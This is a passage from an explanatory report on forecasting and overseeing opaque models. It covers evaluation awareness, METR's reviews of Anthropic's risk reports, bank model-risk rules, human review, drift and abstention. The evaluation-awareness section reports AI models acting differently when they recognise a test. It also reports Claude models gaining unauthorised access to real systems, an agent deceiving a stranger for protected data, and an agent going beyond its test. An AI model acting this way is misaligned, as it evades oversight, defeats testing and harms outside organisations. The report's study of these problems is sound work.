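A model's average score, which companies usually advertise, has an AUC of 0.5 because it gives every question the same forecast. The researchers also trained a language model to predict success directly from the text of the question. It did as well as the readable ratings on familiar tasks and slightly worse on new ones (0.79), but its performance dropped sharply on new benchmarks. Training it took 300 hours on a graphics processor for each model studied, while the readable ratings took four seconds on a laptop.

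This is one of the few results in which something people can understand also gave better forecasts in unfamiliar conditions. But the ratings explain the task, and the language model remains as much a black box as before. A regulator could require forecasts of this kind without asking a provider for access to the model's internals.

At 0.75, the predictor is accurate enough to be useful, but it ranks one pair in four the wrong way round, so the office head would still want caseworkers to check a sample of the claims it marked as safe. The forecasts got worse on new benchmarks mostly for reasoning models, which have since become standard, and the newest models in the study date from early 2025. The study included too few very hard questions to challenge the best models and few tasks that resemble an agent's work. Current models make far fewer mistakes on sums, but they still make strange errors,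 as when the 2026 model misread a piece of code because of the names "max" and "min".

Forecasts also go out of date when a provider updates the model. *Scales++* (2025) uses the same ratings to pick smaller sets of test questions, which should make it cheaper to test each new version.

How an agent completes a task is also worth forecasting, since an agent that retrieves the protected data by deceiving a stranger has still succeeded. Predicting that kind of behaviour requires tests of conduct, which have a problem that tests of arithmetic mostly don't.

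### When a model can recognise a test

Researchers use the term evaluation awareness when a model's reasoning or internal signals indicate that it is distinguishing a test from real use. If its behaviour also depends on that distinction, the test measures the wrong thing. Suppose an agent takes a forbidden action in 5 per cent of real tasks but never in a test that it recognises, and it recognises nine tests in ten. The rate in testing is

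0.05 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.5%

An auditor who runs 300 tests then has a 22 per cent chance of seeing no forbidden action. If she sees none, she would conclude by the usual calculation that the rate is below 1 per cent, but the rate in use is 5 per cent. More tests of the same kind would only make her more confident in the wrong figure.

Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested. Anthropic said that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). AISI found that, in 96 per cent of cases, an earlier version of the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

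Those figures do not establish that the model behaves worse when nobody is testing it. A model can mention that it might be in a test and still act as it otherwise would. And if it suspected a test just as often during real work, its test results would still apply to that work. An auditor needs to know whether the suspicion changes the model's behaviour, which is much harder to find out.

Examining a model's internal workings can help a little. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers found internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 connected with recognising tests. When they weakened these signals, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. This showed that the model's awareness of being tested had improved its scores, though the researchers could not be sure they had removed all of that awareness.

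Experts who test the same models can still disagree about why they behave as they do. Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model in their tests, and newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum reports that the two organisations disagreed about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they recognised they were being evaluated. The improvement should last in real use if it came from training, but may not if it came from recognising the evaluation.

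A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a mistake in the set-up had connected the models to the internet. In such a case, a model could do harm even if it behaves perfectly whenever it treats a situation as real.

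Records of real use avoid part of the problem. In a March review of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, METR (2026) warned that evaluation awareness may have weakened the test results and noted that the assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour. METR based some of its confidence on weeks of public use without a major incident. Such a record is reasonable evidence about common faults but weak evidence about rare ones, and it is not available before release.

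### What METR could and could not confirm

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the models the company had in July posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The report supported this with separate claims, including that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe unnoticed misalignment was very unlikely. Anthropic listed as one limitation that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, might be more common than the company believed.

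Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

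METR could therefore support the conclusion but could not confirm much of the argument for it. A model that can't do something won't do it, whatever its internal signals mean and however well it recognises tests, so limited capability is the easiest basis for predicting its behaviour. But that basis weakens with each more capable model, and METR did not find the other grounds strong enough to replace it.

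Jurkovic and colleagues also worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or cut any part, though it made no cuts and METR did not change its conclusions. A deeper difficulty, according to Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), is that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on the tests companies report. METR therefore had to judge the method and the result together.

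Access then improved quickly. From 15 October, six people from METR could use Anthropic's tools and systems almost as Anthropic's own risk team does, and Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

Even with access to extensive non-public data, METR partly disagreed with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, covers the danger that AI might speed up AI research. METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A regulator who used that threshold to trigger action would need someone other than Anthropic to decide when a model had reached it.

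Outsiders also could not check what METR had seen. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and describe the missing evidence in general terms. Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it, so another expert might well have reached a different conclusion. When a credit bureau claims trade secrets, European courts let a judge or a data protection authority see them. A public authority with the same access as METR could similarly provide a second assessment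 without giving the evidence to Anthropic's competitors.

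## What do supervisors accept when a model cannot be fully explained?

Bank supervisors already have much of the access that METR had to negotiate. They can read a bank's confidential model files, question the people who built a model and press the bank to change it. They have also long dealt with black boxes. In 2001 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, warned that a black box "not well understood by bank personnel" gives no confidence in estimates of default (quoted in Pérez-Cruz et al.).

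Even a readable model can be dangerous. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than 6 billion dollars on credit derivatives, after a new model had roughly halved the reported risk of those trades. At one step, the spreadsheet behind the model divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which halves the result. The bank's reviewers had missed the mistake when they approved the model. Banks and insurers guard against such failures with model risk management, the rules by which they document, validate and monitor the models they use.

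### Where an opaque model breaks the routine

Suppose Miriam's second lender, the one with 500 boosted trees, is a large bank. It starts with an inventory of every model it uses. Under *Guideline E-23*, the model risk rules of Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), the entry for any model with more than negligible risk includes its version, data sources, approved uses, known limitations and next review date. The inventory may omit a model that came inside software the bank bought for another purpose. A language model is hard to list because the same one may summarise complaints and read loan files, and because the bank's own instructions change what it does. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that members of this AI forum discussed in February 2026 how the British rules apply to such instructions and to the systems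 that look up documents for a model.

Supervisors also accept documentation in which the developers write down what the model is for, what it assumes, how it works and where not to use it. The bank's team can describe the data, the settings and the training procedure exactly. But if one of the model's 7,500 questions is whether an account is older than 31 months, the team can explain that choice only by saying that the split reduced the error on past loans. A vendor may decline to provide even this information.

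People who did not build the model then try to find fault with it. This independent validation includes judging whether the design makes sense, which supervisors call conceptual soundness. A reviewer can ask why each item on a scorecard should count. The trees have no list of assumptions to dispute, and with a third-party model the reviewer may have nothing to read. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that Japan accepts validation based on the best available information, while the United Arab Emirates does not let a firm treat a third-party model as fit for purpose unless the firm fully understands it. Taken literally, the Emirati rule would exclude every rented language model.

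Outcomes analysis compares the model's predictions with what happened. If the model gave 1,000 borrowers a 5 per cent chance of default, about 50 should have defaulted. The typical deviation from 50, if borrowers default independently, is

√(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 6.9

so 70 defaults would be nearly three times the typical deviation and hard to put down to luck. In a recession many borrowers default together, and 70 would be less surprising. This step works as well for a black box as for a scorecard, as the Michigan researchers showed with Epic's sepsis model. It breaks down when the results come late, as with a five-year loan, or never, as with a refused applicant.

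The last step, monitoring, repeats some of these checks for as long as the model is in use. It depends on knowing when a model has changed, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what counts as a change in a model that updates itself as new data arrive. They also find it ironic that the models that are hardest to explain face the strictest explanation requirements, because complexity raises a model's risk rating and a higher rating brings stricter requirements.

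### Trading some explanation for performance

When a model cannot be fully explained, banks usually try to compensate with methods such as LIME and SHAP. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five flaws in these methods. Their explanations can misrepresent the model, change drastically when an input changes slightly, fail to hold for a wider population, or mislead while looking plausible. The fifth flaw is that no generally accepted measure shows whether an explanation is correct or complete.

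Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a correctly calculated attribution can still give no guide to how the output would change. The list omits this problem, which may be the most serious flaw for a supervisor who wants to know what a model will do next.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues conclude that supervisors may have to accept less explanation in return for better performance. A supervisor could first require developers to justify a complex model by showing how much it improves on simpler ones, including on highly unusual inputs. It could go further and waive part of the explainability standard for a model that is "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The waiver would cover only models that fall slightly short of the standard, and the supervisor would consider how risky the use is.

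The performance half of this test is workable. On the FICO contest data, the black boxes would have failed it, because logistic regression did just as well. The other half is harder to apply because, as the paper says, there is no accepted measure of how good an explanation is. Without one, a supervisor cannot easily tell whether a model falls slightly or badly short.

The safeguards matter more than the waiver, because they limit the damage when the model is wrong for reasons nobody understands. A bank would repeat its stability tests often, sometimes with outside testers, and monitor the outputs continuously. Automatic circuit breakers would halt the model in extreme conditions, and the bank would have to be ready to stop using it quickly if a fault appeared. The paper also reports advice from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors that an insurer could use a complex model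 only to challenge a traditional one. The comparison might reveal policies that the traditional model had priced too low, but the complex model would not set prices.

For models that determine how much capital a bank must hold, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest restricting opaque models to certain kinds of risk or setting a stricter floor on their results. Basel III, the current international standard, already has a floor for banks' own models, which will reach 72.5 per cent of the result from a standard method. Take a bank whose loans count as 100 million euros of risk under the standard method and 50 million under its own model, with a capital requirement of 8 per cent:

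| Method | Risk that counts | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| Standard method | 100 million | 8 million |
| The bank's own model, no floor | 50 million | 4 million |
| The bank's own model, floor of 72.5% | 72.5 million | 5.8 million |
| The bank's own model, floor of 90% | 90 million | 7.2 million |

The paper does not propose a figure, and the 90 per cent is only an illustration. The bank cannot hold less than the floor requires, however the model fails, and supervisors can be sure of this without understanding the model.

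A floor needs a trusted standard method for comparison, and it limits errors in only one direction. That may be enough when one kind of error is much worse than the other. A benefits office could let a system approve claims but never refuse them or stop a payment, so the worst the system could do alone would be to pay someone too much. The Dutch tax office did roughly the opposite when it withheld money until staff had dealt with the files its model had selected.

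### What the rules asked for in late 2026

American banks followed the guidance SR 11-7 from 2011 until April 2026, when the three federal bank regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance addresses opaque models in one sentence on conceptual soundness, which says that judging a model's theory may be impractical and that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may work better.

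To benchmark the trees, the bank might run them and an ordinary scorecard on 10,000 past applications. If the two models disagree on 600, reviewers can look for a pattern in those cases. They are a good place to look for faults because they show where the trees depart from a model the reviewers understand. But the reviewers would miss any fault that both models have, and there may be many if both learned from the same loans.

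The guidance is not enforceable. Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the guidance defines a model more narrowly than before. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so a calculation like Robodebt's income averaging would probably not count as a model.

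SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI and agents as too new and fast-changing. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the regulators planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI. By June, examiners were raising the subject in routine examinations, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, which supervise about 79 per cent of American banks, published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use.

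The OCC (2026) followed in November with a framework for its own examiners. It calls the technology "Super Intelligence", after a presidential order, and suggests that banks rate each use by what could go wrong and how much people have delegated to the system, rather than by how advanced the system is. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can move money may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists explainability as one of several factors in the rating, along with whether an action can be reversed. This framework sets no enforceable standards either.

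An American bank could therefore satisfy its safety supervisors with benchmarks and good test results and still be unable to use the model for lending. If the bank refuses Miriam a loan, Regulation B entitles her to specific and accurate reasons, which a benchmark does not provide.

Canada's Guideline E-23 takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers AI without that exclusion. After firms asked for more guidance on explainability, OSFI added it throughout the life of a model. Before building a model, its owner considers how much explanation the use requires. Independent reviewers later confirm that the outputs are explainable enough for that use, and the bank reviews the requirement again when it deploys the model.

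The guideline sets no minimum level of explainability. A bank chooses the level according to the model's purpose, its autonomy and its effect on customers. A bank may also approve a model with known weaknesses if it has measures to compensate for them, or if the people responsible justify using the model anyway. The second option is lenient, since a bank could approve a model it can barely explain if the written justification is well argued.

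The EU's AI Act is binding, though its duties for high-risk systems such as credit scoring do not apply until December 2027. Four articles cover the ground of model risk management:

- Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before sale, covering the system's general logic, the main design choices, what the system optimises, the training data and the test results.
- Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically.
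- Article 13 requires the system to be transparent enough for operators to interpret its output, and the provider to supply instructions that state its accuracy and the known circumstances in which it may cause harm.
- Article 14 requires the provider to build the system so that people can oversee it, notice when it goes wrong, override it and stop it.

None of these articles requires an interpretable model. Article 11 would still have helped with the American health-care algorithm, because a hospital that read that the system was built to predict cost might have asked whether cost was the right measure of need. Article 12 is less useful to someone like CK, who wants a past decision reconstructed, because it does not explicitly require the log to hold everything needed to rerun a credit decision. Much of Article 13 is about prediction, since it concerns how often and where a system fails.

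| Rules | What they cover | What they ask about explanation | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | Statistical models and non-generative AI, mainly at large American banks | Interpretability measures or benchmarking may replace theory | Not enforceable |
| OCC framework | Generative AI and agents at national banks | One risk factor among several | Not enforceable |
| Guideline E-23 | All models, including AI, at Canada's federally regulated institutions | The institution sets a level to suit the use | Supervisory expectation from May 2027 |
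| AI Act, Articles 11 to 14 | High-risk systems, including credit scoring | Operators must be able to interpret the output | Binding, from December 2027 for credit |

At meetings in late 2025, several British firms told officials that validating a model by understanding how its inputs lead to its outputs was no longer tenable for the most complex AI (Bank of England, 2026). They wanted more testing, monitoring and limits on what systems can do. By June, a working group in the Bank's AI forum was defining explainability for generative AI by outcomes, including whether a system behaves as intended, according to the forum's minutes. Under that definition, a good test record would count as part of an explanation. That might be convenient for a bank, but it would not help Miriam learn why the bank refused her.

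### Do human reviewers catch errors?

All of these approaches rely on people to catch the model's errors. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
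|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These were trained specialists looking at the original image, and even the most experienced misjudged more than half of the misleading cases. A caseworker who sees only a score and a summary has less information to work with.

Reviewers also find errors harder to spot when they are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. As a system improves and makes fewer errors, its reviewers are likely to miss a larger share of them.

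Review can even add errors. Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of right outputs that she wrongly overturns. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × w

Suppose a caseworker who reviews every decision corrects 60 per cent of the wrong ones and overturns 2 per cent of the right ones. If the system gets 100 claims in 1,000 wrong, she fixes 60 errors and introduces 18, so her review is well worth doing. If it gets only 10 wrong, she fixes 6 and introduces about 20. In that case she should concentrate on the claims that are more likely to be wrong, if they can be identified.

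Real staff sometimes do better than the experiments suggest. For a time, a fault made the Allegheny child-welfare tool show staff some incorrect scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault and they could not see what went into the score. They had the caller's account and the family's records, and may have formed a view before looking at the score. This fits the apartment experiment, in which people were better at resisting a faulty price after writing down their own estimate. In both cases, people seem to have needed an explanation of the model less than they needed their own evidence and a chance to use it.

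The legal scholar Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. Green would require agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they rely on it. Such evidence is not hard to collect. Airport screening software inserts pictures of weapons into the images of real bags and records whether staff notice them. A benefits office could likewise add 50 decisions it knows to be wrong to the caseworkers' queue, and remove them before they affect anyone. If the caseworkers caught 30, the office could estimate that they catch about 45 to 74 per cent of such errors. A supervisor who accepts human review as a substitute for explanation could reasonably ask for that estimate.

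Officials had doubts of their own by 2026. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation internationally, thought it more important for firms to keep overall accountability. Agents make the problem worse because they act so often. If an agent takes 50 steps on each of 1,000 claims a day, and a person spends ten seconds approving each step, the approvals take

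50 × 1,000 × 10 seconds ≈ 139 hours

for a single day's work. In October the FSB called on firms to set clear triggers, based on risk, for when an agent must ask for approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). An earlier draft of its report described six forms of oversight, ranging from approval of every decision to general command, with kill switches and ways for people to contest an output, as the law firm Freshfields explains. Some financial firms already require approval before an agent deals with outside systems. Such a trigger would have been relevant when Mythos 5 went beyond its test and contacted a real developer. Whoever writes the triggers still has to foresee which actions could do serious harm, and make sure that the agent cannot get around them.

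### Watching for drift and controlling changes

A bank that cannot explain a model can at least check whether the world still looks as it did when the model passed its tests. Lenders often use the population stability index for this. It compares the share of applicants in each score band then and now:

index = Σ (share now − share then) × ln(share now / share then)

| Score band | Share then | Share now | Contribution |
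|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 40% | 0.139 |
| Middle | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| High | 30% | 20% | 0.041 |
| Total | | | 0.20 |

Under a common rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 is no cause for concern and one above 0.25 requires action, so the bank would look more closely at an index of 0.20. The calculation doesn't require loan outcomes, so the bank can run it every week.

The index detects a change in who applies, but not in how applicants with a given score behave. If interest rates rise and people with the same scores start to default twice as often, the index stays at zero, and the bank finds out only when the loans fail. Someone who knows that the model relies heavily on income and gives little weight to existing debts could see sooner that higher rates would be a problem. This is one of the better arguments for wanting an explanation as well as a monitor.

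As Covid-19 arrived in the spring of 2020, the number of alerts from the sepsis model rose by more than 40 per cent across 24 American hospitals, although the hospitals had fewer patients. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off that April. Some of the extra alerts may have been justified, since severe Covid-19 can lead to sepsis, but staff could no longer assume that an alert meant what it had meant in January. They could notice this drift by counting alerts, without understanding the model.

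Drift can also come from the operator's or provider's own changes. Suppose the old and new versions of a benefits system each get 95 per cent of 1,000 test claims right. If the two sets of 50 mistakes don't overlap, 100 claims will get a different answer after the update, even though accuracy is unchanged. Comparing only the accuracy rates would miss this, so the office should run both versions on the same claims before switching and review every decision that changes.

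For medical devices whose AI changes often, the US Food and Drug Administration can authorise a plan that states which changes the manufacturer intends to make and how it will test each one. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. The regulator knows in advance how the model may change, even if it can't understand how the model works. An operator that rents a language model rarely has a similar promise from the provider, and should try to negotiate a contract that guarantees at least a fixed version and notice of its withdrawal.

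The quality of a model's explanations may also decline over time. *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) describes a neural network that checked 50,000 financial transactions a day for fraud. It was 98.46 per cent accurate, but when auditors arrived, the explanations for 23 per cent of its decisions fell below the firm's standard. For transactions above 10,000 dollars, the share was 62 per cent. Pathak attributes this to a slow shift in the data that nobody had been measuring.

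This is one practitioner's account of one system, and the figures fit together badly. Pathak says that the share grew by 0.8 percentage points a week and was on course to reach the limit of 25 per cent in week 50. On a straight line, it would have had to start at

25 − (0.8 × 50) = −15 per cent

which is impossible. The standard itself combines how much of the output a few inputs account for, how far LIME and SHAP agree, and how stable the explanations are over time. An explanation could do well on all three and still be wrong about the model. The idea of tracking explanations alongside accuracy is sensible all the same, because a growing disagreement between methods might warn a bank that applicants have moved into a region where the model behaves irregularly. Somebody would have to test whether it does.

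### Letting the system abstain

The insurance supervisors cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also want a system to fail safely or hand over to a person when it meets conditions it cannot handle confidently. A system can do this only if something indicates when its answers are uncertain. Models usually produce a probability with each answer, but it can be far too high.

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues began to develop in the late 1990s, turns such probabilities into a rule with a guarantee. It works with any model, however opaque. A benefits office that wanted the right answer included at least 90 per cent of the time could proceed as follows:

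1. It takes 99 past claims that the system did not learn from and for which it knows the right answer.
2. For each claim, it calculates an error score, which is 1 minus the probability that the system gave to the right answer.
3. It sorts the 99 scores and finds the 90th smallest. Suppose this is 0.7.
4. For a new claim, it keeps every answer that would have an error score of 0.7 or less, which means every answer to which the system gives a probability of at least 0.3.

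If the system gives "entitled" 85 per cent and "not entitled" 15 per cent, only the first answer survives, and the system can decide. If it gives them 60 and 40 per cent, both survive, and the claim goes to a caseworker. With n past claims and a tolerated error rate α, the office uses the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and the method guarantees that

P(the right answer is among those kept) ≥ 1 − α

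If the new claim is of the same kind as the 99 old ones, the error score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the ranks among all 100 scores. That score therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the office keeps the right answer.

That argument assumes exchangeability, which means that the old and new claims were equally likely to arrive in any order. Drift breaks this assumption. If a new law brings in many seasonal workers, the 99 old claims no longer represent the new ones, and the true rate may be well below 90 per cent without the method detecting it. In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a version that becomes more cautious after each mistake and less cautious after each success, which keeps the long-run error rate on target even as conditions change. But the office has to learn the right answer soon after each decision,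 which is possible for a parcel delivery and much harder for a loan.

Supervisors could also easily read too much into the 90 per cent guarantee, which covers all claims together, including those that go to caseworkers. Suppose the office receives 1,000 claims, and the system keeps both possible answers for 500 of them and sends those to caseworkers. One of the two answers must be right, so all 100 errors that the guarantee allows could fall among the 500 claims that the system decides alone, making one automatic decision in five wrong. An office should therefore measure the error rate among automatic decisions directly, for instance by checking a random sample of 300.

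The guarantee also holds only on average across people. If a tenth of claimants are self-employed, Patterned could satisfy a 90 per cent guarantee while giving every one of them a confident wrong answer. The office can fix this by collecting past claims from self-employed people and using them to calculate a separate limit for that group. But it must already suspect that employment status matters, and it needs enough past claims from each group.

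Abstention at least makes better use of reviewers. Suppose the system would have decided 30 per cent of the uncertain claims wrongly. In every 1,000 of these claims, the caseworker who corrects 60 per cent of errors and overturns 2 per cent of right decisions would correct 180 wrong decisions and overturn 14 right ones. The same caseworker did more harm than good when she checked every decision from a system that was nearly always right.

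Letting a model abstain may not benefit everybody. Erik Jones and colleagues found in 2021 that abstention usually raised models' average accuracy but could widen the gap between groups, and sometimes made the remaining answers less accurate for the group that was already worst off. A model can be confidently wrong about a group that was rare in its training data, in which case it answers when it should abstain. If it does abstain, people in that group wait longer than everyone else, possibly for months if the office has too few caseworkers.
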